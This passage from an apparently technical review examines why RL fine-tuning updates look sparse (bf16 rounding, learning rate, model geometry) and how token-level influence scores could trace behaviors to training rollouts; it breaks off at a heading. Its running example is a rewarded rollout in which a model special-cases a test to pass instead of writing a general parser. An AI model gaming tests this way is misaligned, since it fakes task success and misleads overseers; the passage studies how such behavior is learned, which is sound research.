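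4. Compare the resulting weights, $\theta_{\text{sub}}$, and the model's test scores with those from the first run.

Mukherjee and colleagues did this with two quite different methods. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-weight Tulu model on general preference data, and PRIME to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems.

| Method | Weights equal in the two trained models | Test | Full training | Masked training |
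|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 94.0% | Average of five reasoning and knowledge tests | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| PRIME | 90.5% | MATH500 | 69.8 | 72.2 |

The masked models did at least as well as the fully trained ones on every test. The PRIME gain is 12 of the 500 problems, so it's better evidence that freezing weights didn't hurt performance than that it helped.

The frozen weights had to agree, which makes the overall agreement in weights less impressive. In the released models trained by these methods, 18.6 percent of weights changed under DPO and 23.0 percent under PRIME. If the masks left about the same shares of weights trainable, roughly two thirds of the trainable weights under DPO, and three fifths under PRIME, ended at the same value in both runs.

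All the weights agreed within a looser tolerance of 0.0001. But at that tolerance, two of the three reinforcement-learning models that Yu and colleagues measured also match their starting models, in 94.2 and 99.99 percent of weights. Agreement at 0.0001 is therefore weak evidence that training took the same course.

The mask also comes from the finished run, so this test doesn't show that the weights could have been identified before training. Zhu and colleagues instead built masks from the pretrained weights alone. When they trained mostly small weights and avoided those that contribute most to a matrix's main directions, training closely followed the course of ordinary reinforcement learning.

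The original test did not include a comparison with a random mask of the same size. Yu and colleagues made that comparison for on-policy distillation. Full training reached an average of 35.52 on the two AIME tests, training with the mask from a finished run reached 35.10, and training with a random mask reached 32.92. The starting model averaged about 26.8, so training with the random mask still produced roughly 70 percent of the gain from full training.

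Random masks can do even better with larger steps. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained random sets of 1 percent of the weights in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They set the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, 100 times higher than in full training. Nearly all of the 20 masks they tried matched or beat full training on mathematics and sorting tasks, even though any two masks had almost no weights in common. The models are small and the tasks fairly easy, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that one particular subnetwork is special.

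Training can adapt to whichever weights are free to move, but once it has stored a change in some of them, the model may depend on that change. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that removing random parts of a finished update steadily lowered performance after reinforcement learning but hardly affected it after supervised fine-tuning.

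### How far the same weights recur

Mukherjee and colleagues next compared which weights separate runs changed. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the sets that two runs changed, the first run's overlap with the second is $|I_1 \cap I_2| / |I_1|$, the share of its changed weights that the second run also changed. By chance, this would equal the share of all weights that the second run changed. The first two comparisons in the table use DPO on the same Tulu model, and the last compares DPO with PRIME, both starting from the same Eurus model. All figures are percentages.

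| What differed | First run's weights also changed in the second | By chance | Second run's weights also changed in the first | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 36.7 |
| Training data | 26.7 | 14.6 | 67.1 | 36.7 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1 | 23.0 | 33.2 | 12.9 |

The overlaps are well above chance in every case. But even when only the seed differed, about 40 percent of the weights that changed in one run did not change in the other, so the subnetwork varies considerably between runs.

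Other teams found similar recurrence. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from one starting point with different data and algorithms. In one layer, two runs both changed about 58 percent of the weights that either changed, compared with 43 percent expected by chance. Yu and colleagues found overlaps of 2.3 to 3.1 times chance between reinforcement learning and distillation, and between distillation runs with different teachers or data.

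The training data seems to have little effect on which weights recur. The overlap was 60.5 percent when only the seed changed and 67.1 percent when the data changed from general preferences to mathematics, and the table gives the same chance level, 36.7 percent, for both. The mathematics run changed fewer weights, and those may be the ones that move most easily, but the comparison gives no evidence that training on different data changes different weights.

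An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the starting model determines which weights training changes. They rotated some of its weight matrices in a way that left its outputs unchanged, and the overlap in changed weights disappeared. Which weights recur must therefore depend on how the pretrained model happens to store what it computes.

Two runs can also change the same weights in unrelated ways. The updates $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ to four weights change the same two weights but are orthogonal, so neither moves the weights in the other's direction. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that updates from two reinforcement-learning models are nearly orthogonal at the same layer, and *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) finds the same for training on different tasks.

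### Why the updates are sparse

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would write itself. They reason that a model needs little change to learn from text it already gives high probability. This is consistent with the small gradients at likely tokens.

Experiments tested the effect of the kind of text separately from that of the algorithm. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained to imitate its own correct answers, about 90 percent of its weights stayed the same, even though this was supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7 percent unchanged. The usual methods for keeping a model near its starting point mattered much less. GRPO left 69.8 percent of weights unchanged with a penalty for drifting from the starting model and 68.8 percent without it.

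*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) challenges this explanation. The researchers trained small student models to match a teacher's predictions on text from either the student or the teacher, with other settings kept the same. At a learning rate of 0.00001, between 85.3 and 89.6 percent of weights stayed the same. At 0.00005, only 51.9 to 60.0 percent did. The source of the text made little difference, and in every matched comparison, training on the teacher's text left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's.

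They also looked up the learning rates used to train the models in the original study. The median was ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning and preference methods, which could explain much of the contrast. Yu and colleagues' comparison of distillation and supervised fine-tuning has the same tenfold difference in learning rate.

Learning rate doesn't explain every case either. Mistral ORPO beta had a higher learning rate than the Tulu models had in supervised fine-tuning, yet 76.9 percent of its weights stayed the same. It was also trained directly from a base model on a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't fit the original explanation well. The controlled experiments make learning rate the better-supported cause, but they cover distillation in models of at most 1.5 billion weights, not reinforcement learning with a reward.

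### Tracing a behavior through the changed weights

If the subnetwork finding is right, tracing a behavior to training tokens could become cheaper. Let $f$ measure how strongly a model shows some behavior, such as refusing. A small plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on one token changes $f$ by approximately

$$\Delta f \approx \eta A \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i}\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

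If only a fifth of the weights matter, the sum needs only those terms, so each gradient for a model with 7 billion weights would take 1.4 billion numbers instead of 7 billion. One could also return some of the changed weights to their old values and see whether the behavior disappears.

But a small set of weights does not imply a small set of responsible tokens. For the matrix that turns a model's final hidden vector $h$ into raw scores, one token's gradient is $(e_y - p)h^\top$, which has rank one but is nonzero at almost every weight. This gradient has the pattern of $L$, while the finished updates look like $S$, so the sparsity can't come simply from a few tokens each changing a few weights.

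The retraining test doesn't identify those tokens either, because it freezes weights but still trains on every token. If runs that train on preferences and runs that train on mathematics change many of the same weights, researchers can't tell from the location of a change which data caused it, and would have to use its direction instead.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compared the 16 largest directions in pairs of updates, on a scale where 1 means that they span the same space. Two DPO runs with different seeds scored 0.28, and DPO compared with a swapped version scored 0.27. If the swap exchanged the preferred and rejected answers, the measure barely distinguishes a preference from its opposite, because it ignores the sign of a change. It would be more useful to retrain without the suspected rollouts and compare the signed changes at the weights that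 both runs updated.

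## Whether sparse weight changes reflect learning or rounding

In the original study, Mukherjee and colleagues counted unchanged weights by comparing values stored in bf16. A small change may not show in that format, so a weight counted as unchanged could still have moved slightly during training.

### How rounding hides a step

A bf16 number has seven fraction bits, which give 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart. As a rule of thumb, an update changes the stored weight once it reaches 1/256 of the weight's size, or about 0.00008 here.

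AdamW divides out the size of the gradient, so each of its steps is usually about as large as the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, the weight needs about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. The exact number depends on where the weight starts, and is 21 if it starts exactly at a stored value, because the rounding boundary is then half a spacing (0.000061) away. A smaller weight, such as 0.0005, can change in a single step.

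If a training program keeps its weights only in bf16, each of those steps rounds away and the weight never moves. Most programs instead keep a second copy in float32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, and convert it to bf16 for computation. Small steps can then add up in the float32 copy, and 26 of them are enough to change the bf16 weight if they all have the same sign. If their signs are random, the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the change takes about 26², or nearly 700, steps.

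### Dense gradients, unchanged weights

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect one step at a time. They trained five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics, using GRPO at a learning rate of 0.000003. After each of the 400 steps, they converted the weights to bf16 and compared them with the previous step's. About 99 percent of the weights were unchanged, and the figure stayed above 98 percent at every step. Yet about 99 percent of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, so the sparsity appeared only after rounding.

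The sizes of the weights predict most of this sparsity. At that learning rate, a single typical step survives rounding only in weights with a magnitude below about 0.0008. Between 94.8 and 97.6 percent of the weights in these models are larger, and the median magnitude is between 0.010 and 0.018. In tests, learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so rounding hides most steps at the rates that work for reinforcement learning.

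The same weights often change from step to step, or they change back. Miahi and Belilovsky found that fewer than 2 percent of weights differed after eight steps, whereas nearly 8 percent would have differed if each step had changed a different 1 percent. One would expect this from small weights, which change easily, and from weights whose float32 copy is close to a rounding boundary.

The most direct test is to train without bf16. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor* while studying sparse updates as one possible reason that reinforcement learning makes models forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. When they repeated the same training in float32, the models performed identically, but their updates had no sparsity. For a weight near 0.02, a step of 0.000003 is about 1,600 times the spacing between float32 values, so the step isn't lost to rounding. The exact zeros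 in the earlier counts therefore come from the number format. This result doesn't show that training moves all weights equally, because an update with no zeros can still be much larger at some weights than at others.

The optimizer also affects how many weights change. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), the team that first reported the sparsity, now attribute it to many near-zero updates that rounding removes. They compared AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate and, unlike AdamW, doesn't enlarge the steps of weights with small gradients. In Qwen3-8B, AdamW left 91.30 percent of weights unchanged and SGD left 99.99 percent. Average accuracy over six tests was 55.6 percent with AdamW and 55.8 percent with SGD for short answers, and 69.5 and 70.0 percent for longer ones.

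Depending on the optimizer, the same training task can change 9 percent of the stored weights or 0.01 percent, with about the same result. This undermines the idea that a task needs a particular set of weights, and it suggests that very few stored changes may be enough. But the count again ignores changes smaller than 0.00001, which may also contribute to the gain. Restoring all the other weights to their starting values and testing the model again would show whether the counted 0.01 percent produces the gain alone.

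One of their measurements may also explain why supervised fine-tuning changes so many more weights. They compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. Updates in the same direction can cross a rounding boundary at 0.02 in 26 steps, whereas unrelated updates need hundreds. Together with the higher learning rates common in supervised fine-tuning, this could account for much of the contrast even if both methods are biased toward the same weights.

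### A count that allows for the format

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the updates look sparse but argue that it isn't the whole explanation. They first replaced the original count's fixed tolerance of 0.00001, which treats a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 as unchanged even though more than a hundred bf16 values lie between the two. Their rule treats two values as equal if they differ by at most a thousandth of the larger one, which bf16 numbers do only when their stored bits are identical.

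By this count, between 36 and 92 percent of weights stayed the same in models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning updates are still sparser, but less so than the earlier figures suggested. The model-merging study *Sparsity Curse* used the fixed tolerance on two of the same released models, so the results can be compared directly.

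| Model | Trained on | Unchanged, fixed tolerance | Unchanged, format-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | mathematics | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder 1.5B | programming | 70.3% | 45.5% |

The tolerance probably doesn't explain the whole gap of nearly 25 points. In bf16, the smallest possible change to a weight is below a tolerance of 0.00001 only if the weight is smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude. Miahi and Belilovsky examined a Qwen model of similar size and found that roughly 95 percent of its weights were larger than 0.0016. The two teams may also have loaded or converted the files differently. In either case, a sparsity percentage is hard to interpret without the rule used to decide which weights changed.

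The two kinds of training also overlap more than those ranges suggest. *Sparsity Curse* lists one model with 60.4 percent of its weights unchanged after supervised fine-tuning and one with only 46.5 percent unchanged after reinforcement learning, both measured with the fixed tolerance.

Zhu and colleagues then raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning to reveal weight updates that had been too small to show, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. This agrees with the float32 result and with Piskorz and colleagues' finding that the learning rate largely controls sparsity in distillation.

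### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model, as well as rounding, affects which weights change. Rounding alone would make the pattern depend only on the size of each weight and the noise in its steps. In their account, an update passes through three "gates".

The KL anchor limits how far one step can go. Because the model trains on its own text and the algorithm restrains large changes, each step changes its predictions only slightly. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after a step is at most $K$, the length of the step in weight space satisfies approximately

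$$\|\Delta\| \le \sqrt{2K/\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is a lower limit on how strongly the predictions respond to movement in the directions that the step uses. Halving the allowed movement requires a divergence a quarter as large. The limit is only informative if $\mu$ isn't tiny, and a model with billions of weights probably has many directions that barely affect its predictions.

Model geometry is supposed to determine where the step goes. A pretrained weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input far more than others. The theory predicts that updates avoid these principal directions, because moving along them would change the model's behavior too much. A standard result limits how far an update $\Delta W$ can turn the $k$ strongest directions:

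$$\sin(\text{angle}) \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the $k$-th direction. If the gap between the two strengths is 1 and the update has size 0.01, the angle can't exceed 0.6 degrees.

Rounding to bf16 hides weight changes that are too small to register, so if training changes some weights slightly more than others, the result looks like a sharp boundary between changed and unchanged weights.

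The experiments support the geometry gate more than the mathematics does. Both inequalities show that a small update can't disturb the matrix much, but they apply equally to a small update from supervised fine-tuning. Neither shows that reinforcement learning moves the weights more in some directions than in others.

The experiments find such a pattern. After reinforcement learning, the strongest directions of each matrix had rotated only slightly and their strengths were almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. Zhu and colleagues also marked "principal weights", the positions with the largest values in a low-rank approximation of each matrix. Reinforcement learning changed these less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. The same pattern appeared in agents trained to search the web or fix software, and in models trained on human preferences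 with DPO.

### Rotating the weights

Their strongest experiment, the rotation mentioned earlier, changes how a model stores a computation without changing the computation itself. In an attention layer, which lets a position use information from earlier text, one matrix $W_v$ extracts the information and another, $W_o$, passes it on. The result depends on the product $W_v W_o^\top$. If $R$ is a rotation, then $R R^\top$ is the identity and

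$$(W_v R)(W_o R)^\top = W_v R R^\top W_o^\top = W_v W_o^\top.$$

Zhu and colleagues rotated these matrices in layers 20 and 25 of Qwen3-4B-Base. In layer 20 they also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the layer. They trained the altered model and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to the chance level in the two altered layers but stayed high in the others.

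The data and the reward alone therefore can't determine which positions recur. But rotation changes the size of individual weights. Two weights of 0.03 and 0.0005 rotated by 45 degrees become about 0.022 and 0.021 in size, so the smaller weight, which a single step could have changed, is now much harder to change. Reordering the heads preserves the sizes but moves the weights to other positions. The rounding account therefore predicts the same loss of overlap as the geometry account.

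### Could weight size alone produce the overlap?

Zhu and colleagues measured the overlap between their five runs with a Jaccard index, which is the number of weights that two runs both changed divided by the number that at least one of them changed. The index was about 0.58 in the 13th layer, compared with 0.43 by chance.

A simple calculation shows how much of that excess rounding could produce. Suppose that the weights follow a bell curve around zero, as do the distances they move in a run, and that the movements are unrelated to the weights and between runs. A weight counts as changed if it moved by more than 1/256 of its size. Let $r$ be 256 times the standard deviation of the movements divided by that of the weights. The share of weights that one run changes, and the share that two runs both leave alone, are then

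$$p = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan r, \qquad u = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{1 + r^2},$$

and the Jaccard index is $(2p - 1 + u)/(1 - u)$. A chance level of 0.43 means that each run changes about 60 percent of the weights, which gives $r \approx 1.38$ and $u \approx 0.22$. The expected overlap is then about 0.55. For the layer's attention output matrix, the same calculation gives 0.52, compared with a measured 0.55 and a chance level of 0.37.

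Weight size alone could thus produce roughly four fifths of the excess overlap. This estimate is rough, because real weights don't follow a perfect bell curve and the five runs changed different shares of them. Still, the measured overlap is weak evidence that training favors particular weights for reasons other than size. The remaining fifth could come from such a preference or from a poor fit between the bell curves and the real weights.

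Rounding could also explain why principal weights change less often than others. Principal weights have large values in the low-rank version of the matrix, so most are probably large in the matrix itself, and rounding hides changes to large weights. When Zhu and colleagues removed the small weights from the principal set, its overlap with the changed weights dropped further, as both the learning and rounding explanations predict. A fairer test would compare how often principal and other weights of the same size changed.

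The changed weights also form stripes along the rows and columns of the matrices, and the stripes stay in place during training. Noise wouldn't create stripes, but rows of unusually small weights could, so the same comparison by weight size would help here too.

Zhu and colleagues first reply that their software keeps the optimizer's values in float32, so small steps should accumulate and eventually show up in the weights unless something keeps them small. But steps accumulate this way only if they mostly point in the same direction, and the near-zero similarity between successive gradients suggests that they don't. The sparsity can therefore be explained without a separate bias.

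The other reply uses masks built from the pretrained weights. One mask allowed changes only to weights that were small or outside the principal set, about 70 percent of the total. Training with this mask followed ordinary training more closely than training with a random mask of the same size. Training only the principal half of the weights progressed slowest. But freezing large weights mostly blocks changes that bf16 would have hidden anyway, so this ranking is also expected if the sparsity comes from rounding.

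An experiment with low-rank adapters is harder to explain by rounding. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that trains the principal directions of each matrix, did no better than ordinary LoRA across three adapter ranks and three learning rates, and it often collapsed at higher learning rates. This supports the idea that large movements along principal directions harm reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that ordinary training avoids them for that reason.

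Rounding at low learning rates is enough to explain why so many weights look unchanged, and together with weight size it could explain most of the recurrence between runs. Zhu and colleagues count weight size as part of the pretrained model's geometry, and in that broad sense they are right that the model biases the updates. Their stronger claim is that training steers updates away from principal directions whatever the number format. One could test this by training twice in float32 on different data, grouping the weights by size, and checking whether the same weights within each group move furthest in both runs. Strong agreement would support the geometry account, because rounding would play no part in the result.

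### What happens when sparse updates are combined

If two runs changed separate sets of weights for separate skills, combining the resulting models should be easy. *Sparsity Curse* tested this by merging models, or combining their weights without further training. The simplest method averages the weights. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K (school-level word problems), the harder MATH set and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

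| Models averaged | Test | The two models alone | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 7B models, reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 87.3 and 90.8 | 82.4 |
| Two 7B models, reinforcement learning | MATH | 72.5 and 80.1 | 63.0 |
| Two 7B models, supervised fine-tuning | GSM8K | 86.8 and 86.2 | 94.2 |
| Two 7B models, supervised fine-tuning | MATH | 71.5 and 45.5 | 71.9 |
| DeepScaleR and DeepCoder | HumanEval | 32.9 and 36.6 | 15.2 |

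Averaging weights helped the 7B models trained by supervised fine-tuning but hurt those trained by reinforcement learning. On MATH, the merged reinforcement-learning model scored below the model both runs started from (71.5). If the two updates added up, averaging them should have kept some of the gain. *Sparsity Curse* attributes the loss to fragile "shortcuts" that separate runs find in different directions.

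Some of these scores may reflect answer format as well as ability. On its own, DeepCoder scored 4.8 percent on GSM8K but 57.3 percent on MATH, a gap that is hard to explain by mathematical skill. Most of the models also come from the Qwen family, and the study merged only two at a time. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat finished updates as independent parts. Influence scores often sum small effects from many pieces of training data, and effects that add up over one small step may not add up over a whole run.

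### What a weight's location reveals about its training data

In the merging study, too, the location of the changed weights is a poor guide to the training data. Training DeepScaleR on mathematics changed 22.6 percent of its weights, and training DeepCoder on programming changed 29.7 percent. 18.5 percent of the weights changed in both runs, compared with the 6.7 percent expected by chance. So about four in five of the weights that changed in the mathematics run also changed in the programming run.

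Neither the positions of the changed weights nor the direction of the changes separates mathematics from programming in these models. Of the weights changed in both DeepScaleR, the mathematics model, and DeepCoder, the programming model, only about a tenth moved in opposite directions. In a pair of 7B models that both trained on mathematics, the share was 49 percent, about what chance would give. The agreement between DeepScaleR and DeepCoder could have a simple cause, such as a shared training recipe or a shared stretch of training. Counting signs also ignores how far each weight moved.

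Rounding also makes it harder to find out when a model learned something by comparing saved versions of it. In the opening example, the stored value of the weight changes at about the 26th step, but each of the previous 25 steps contributed just as much, so it would be a mistake to credit the change to the rollouts in the last batch alone. An investigator would need the float32 copy, which records every step, or would have to retrain without some of the rollouts.

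### Why sparse weights and sparse token changes are separate findings

It is tempting to connect the two kinds of sparsity and suppose that a few changed weights alter a few predictions. But a language model uses the same weights at every position. To a first approximation, the change in a token's raw score at position $t$ is

$$\Delta z_t \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \theta_i}\, \Delta\theta_i.$$

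If most of the $\Delta\theta_i$ are zero, the sum has fewer nonzero terms, but those terms can still affect every position. For example, changing one weight that rescales a signal at every position could shift every prediction slightly.

Changing more weights also doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior more. The rotation experiment changes nearly every weight in the rotated matrices but none of the predictions. Training in float32 changed every weight and produced the same performance.

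The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on behavior. In a small image-classification task, Shenfeld and colleagues tried to predict how much a model would forget. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's old and new predictions on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 percent.

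Changes in predictions can be sparse for a separate reason, because converting raw scores into probabilities shrinks changes where the model is already nearly certain. Suppose training raises one token's raw score by 0.5 relative to the only alternative. The token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.62 if the two were equally likely, but only from 0.99 to 0.994 if the model already strongly favored it, which is about one-thirtieth of the change. Since a model is nearly certain at about half of all positions, an update that shifted raw scores everywhere would still leave many predictions almost unchanged.

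Weight changes and token changes may both be sparse because learning rates are small and training runs are short. Smaller steps leave more weights within their rounding intervals and also shift raw scores less. An experiment could repeat one training run in bf16 and in float32, then count the divergent positions in each model. If the counts matched while the share of unchanged weights fell to zero in float32, this would show that the sparsity of token changes doesn't depend on the sparsity of changes to the stored weights.

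## The case for scoring tokens instead of episodes

The location of a changed weight is little help in identifying which training text changed it. Influence scores estimate the effect of the text directly. Some methods score whole episodes, but scoring individual tokens gives more detail, because an episode's score is the sum of its token scores and very different token scores can have the same sum.

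### An episode's influence as a sum

As before, let $f(\theta)$ measure a behavior, such as the average log-probability that the model gives to code that special-cases a test, over a set of new programming tasks. One plain gradient step on a single rollout moves the weights by $\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the rollout's policy gradient. To first order, $f$ changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

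$$\Delta f \approx \langle \nabla f, \eta g \rangle = \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad s_t = A \,\big\langle \nabla_\theta f,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \big\rangle.$$

The token score $s_t$ is positive if the update at token $t$ strengthens the behavior and negative if it weakens it. The episode score is $S = \sum_t s_t$. This equality is exact because inner products distribute over sums. The approximation comes from treating $f$ as linear over the step. Halving the step halves the predicted change and cuts the leading error to a quarter.

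Token scores can still be summed if the loss is divided by the rollout's length, which scales all of that rollout's scores equally, or if clipping sets some of them to zero. The sum is less reliable over a whole training run with an adaptive optimizer.

Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, use the episode version during PPO training. They score each episode by the inner product of its gradient and a reference gradient, which comes from written solutions that people prefer. They then drop episodes with negative scores and weight the others in proportion to their scores. The method simplifies TracIn, which multiplies such products by the learning rate and adds them up over a run's saved checkpoints. In their main results, exact-match accuracy was 3.2 to 12.6 points higher than with ordinary PPO in all 15 combinations of five models and three tests. Some of that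 gain may come from the reference solutions, which ordinary PPO doesn't use at this stage.

Episode scores can be useful, but they only let a developer keep, drop or reweight a whole text, even if its harmful and helpful parts are ten words apart.

### What the total hides

In the earlier coding example, the rewarded rollout reads, "Let's see. The parser still fails. The test only checks 1h30m, so I will return 90 for that input." Suppose $f$ measures special-casing and only three tokens have nonzero scores. The token "return" scores +0.9. The token "parser" scores −0.8, because a model that mentions the parser more often also keeps working on it more often. The token "see" scores +0.05, which brings the total to +0.15. A second rollout has the same total, from three tokens that score +0.05 each. The table shows the predicted change in $f$, omitting the learning rate.

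| Update | First rollout (+0.9, −0.8, +0.05) | Second rollout (+0.05 three times) |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| First token masked | −0.75 | +0.10 |
| Second token masked | +0.95 | +0.10 |
| Third token masked | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Whole rollout dropped | 0 | 0 |

The two totals alone give no reason to treat the rollouts differently. Dropping either rollout removes a small push toward special-casing. But in the first, masking "return" works better than dropping the whole rollout, because the remaining tokens then push against special-casing. Masking "parser" by mistake makes the push toward special-casing about six times as strong. In the second rollout, no single token matters much, so dropping the episode is the simplest remedy and token scores add nothing.

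If the first two scores were +0.9 and −0.9, the episode would score only 0.05, and a filter that selects for large totals would miss a rollout containing a strong push toward special-casing.

Long rollouts make this worse. Suppose one token in a 4,000-token text scores 0.9. The other scores are unrelated to each other and average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so their sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2. A rollout with the decisive token would outscore one without it only about 58 percent of the time, even though that token's score is 18 standard deviations above the mean of the others. Real scores probably include more extreme values, so the token would stand out less. The total is still the right estimate of what this one step does to $f$, but it is a poor guide to which part of the text would have the same effect in other rollouts.

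### How one token's update reaches another

One token's update affects other tokens through the shared weights. This effect is easiest to calculate for the output layer, which turns a hidden vector $h$ into raw scores. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to this layer's weights is again $(e_y - p)h^\top$, where $e_y - p$ is the prediction error.

Let $u$ be the token that training updates and $o$ a token whose probability we observe elsewhere. The inner product of their gradients factors:

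$$\big\langle (e_u - p_u)h_u^\top,\ (e_o - p_o)h_o^\top \big\rangle = \langle e_u - p_u,\ e_o - p_o \rangle \cdot \langle h_u, h_o \rangle.$$

The coupling is the overlap of the prediction errors times the overlap of the hidden states. The first factor is large if the model split its probability among the same words at both positions. The second is large if the model represents the two contexts similarly. If either factor is zero, a small update to the output layer at $u$ leaves the log-probability of $o$ unchanged.

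The table covers another task, in which the observed token is "return" and the model gives "return" and "parse" equal probability. All the numbers are invented.

| Updated token | Overlap of errors | Overlap of hidden states | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "return", at 0.5 against "parse" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "parse", at 0.5 against "return" | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| "return", at 0.99 against "parse" | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
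| "return", at 0.5, in an unrelated context | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| "blue", at 0.5 against "red" | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The push on the observed token is the coupling times the advantage. In a rollout with an advantage of +1.73, the token in the first row raises the log-probability of "return" in the other task, while in a failed rollout with an advantage of −0.58, the same token lowers it. A token's score for a behavior is the sum of these products over all the tokens in texts that show the behavior.

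The formula covers only one layer. Updates to earlier layers also change the hidden states, and the effects of those updates on other positions don't necessarily follow the same product.

### Correct words in wrong answers

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, derived this coupling for GRPO and tested it. They chose $f$ to be the log-likelihood of the correct rollouts in a group. They found that training on the group sometimes barely raises this log-likelihood or even lowers it, although one would expect it to rise. They call this effect lazy likelihood displacement.

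To measure this, they sampled eight rollouts for each mathematics question and kept the questions with both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they restored the original weights, took one GRPO update and measured the change in the correct rollouts' average log-likelihood. In a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model, this log-likelihood fell for a significant share of questions. When they set the negative advantages to zero, so that only correct rollouts contributed, it improved much more for most of these questions.

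Penalizing a wrong rollout can also make correct rollouts less likely, because they share tokens. For example, one question asks how many odd primes there are below 30. A wrong rollout lists the primes correctly, then leaves 29 out of the list of odd numbers and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes every token in it, including "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which also lowers the probability of those words in the correct rollouts, where they appear in similar contexts.

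Deng and colleagues score each token in a wrong rollout by summing its couplings with all the tokens in the group's correct rollouts. Their derivation treats each hidden vector as a free variable instead of the output of shared layers, and the score leaves out terms that depend on the output matrix, so the score has to be tested by experiment.

The first experiment combined the token couplings into one score per question and tested whether it predicted which questions would improve least. On the DeepSeek model, with 57 questions, the ten with the worst scores included 50 percent of the ten that improved least, against 17.5 percent expected by chance. The 15 with the worst scores included 75 percent, against 26.3 percent by chance. For a Qwen mathematics model, the corresponding figures were 60 and 75 percent, against 21.3 and 31.9 percent. These are good predictions for a calculation that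 uses only the last layer, but they are based on totals for whole questions, so they don't test the scores of individual tokens.

The second experiment tests individual tokens. The researchers removed the penalty from the highest-scoring tokens in wrong rollouts, took one update, and compared the result with removing it from the same number of random tokens. Removing it from random tokens helped a little. Removing it from the highest-scoring tokens raised the likelihood of correct rollouts more than ordinary GRPO did on every question shown, and consistently more than removing it from random tokens. This is the best evidence here that token scores predict training effects, because the experiment changes the update and compares the result with a matched control. However, it covers only one step, and $f$ is the likelihood of texts in the same training group, which is an easier target than behavior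 on new prompts.

Over full training runs, the benefit is smaller. In five comparisons on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, weakening the penalty on the selected tokens raised average accuracy over five mathematics tests by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The largest gain comes entirely from five more correct answers on a 40-problem test. On the 1.5B mathematics model, average accuracy was 41.14% with GRPO and 41.94% with the token method. It was 40.00% when the penalty was weakened on all tokens in wrong rollouts, and 39.84% when that penalty was removed. If these small differences are real, the choice of tokens matters, because weakening or removing the penalty on whole rollouts lowered accuracy.

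*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use tools. Training does not update on the text a tool returns, but that text stays in the context and affects later hidden states. The paper proves versions of the result for single actions and for whole trajectories. The harm is greater when the model gave the wrong response a low probability, which makes the prediction errors larger, and when the wrong response's hidden states resemble those of a correct response.

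The same mechanism matters when tracing a disposition to its source in training. In the coding example, the three failed attempts at a general parser each have an advantage of −0.58, so together they carry as much weight as the rollout that special-cased the test. Their updates lower the probability of phrases such as "write a general parser" in similar tasks. The model may therefore have learned to special-case tests partly from rollouts that contain no special-casing, and someone who searched only the rollouts that show the behavior would miss them.

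### A signed score for every token

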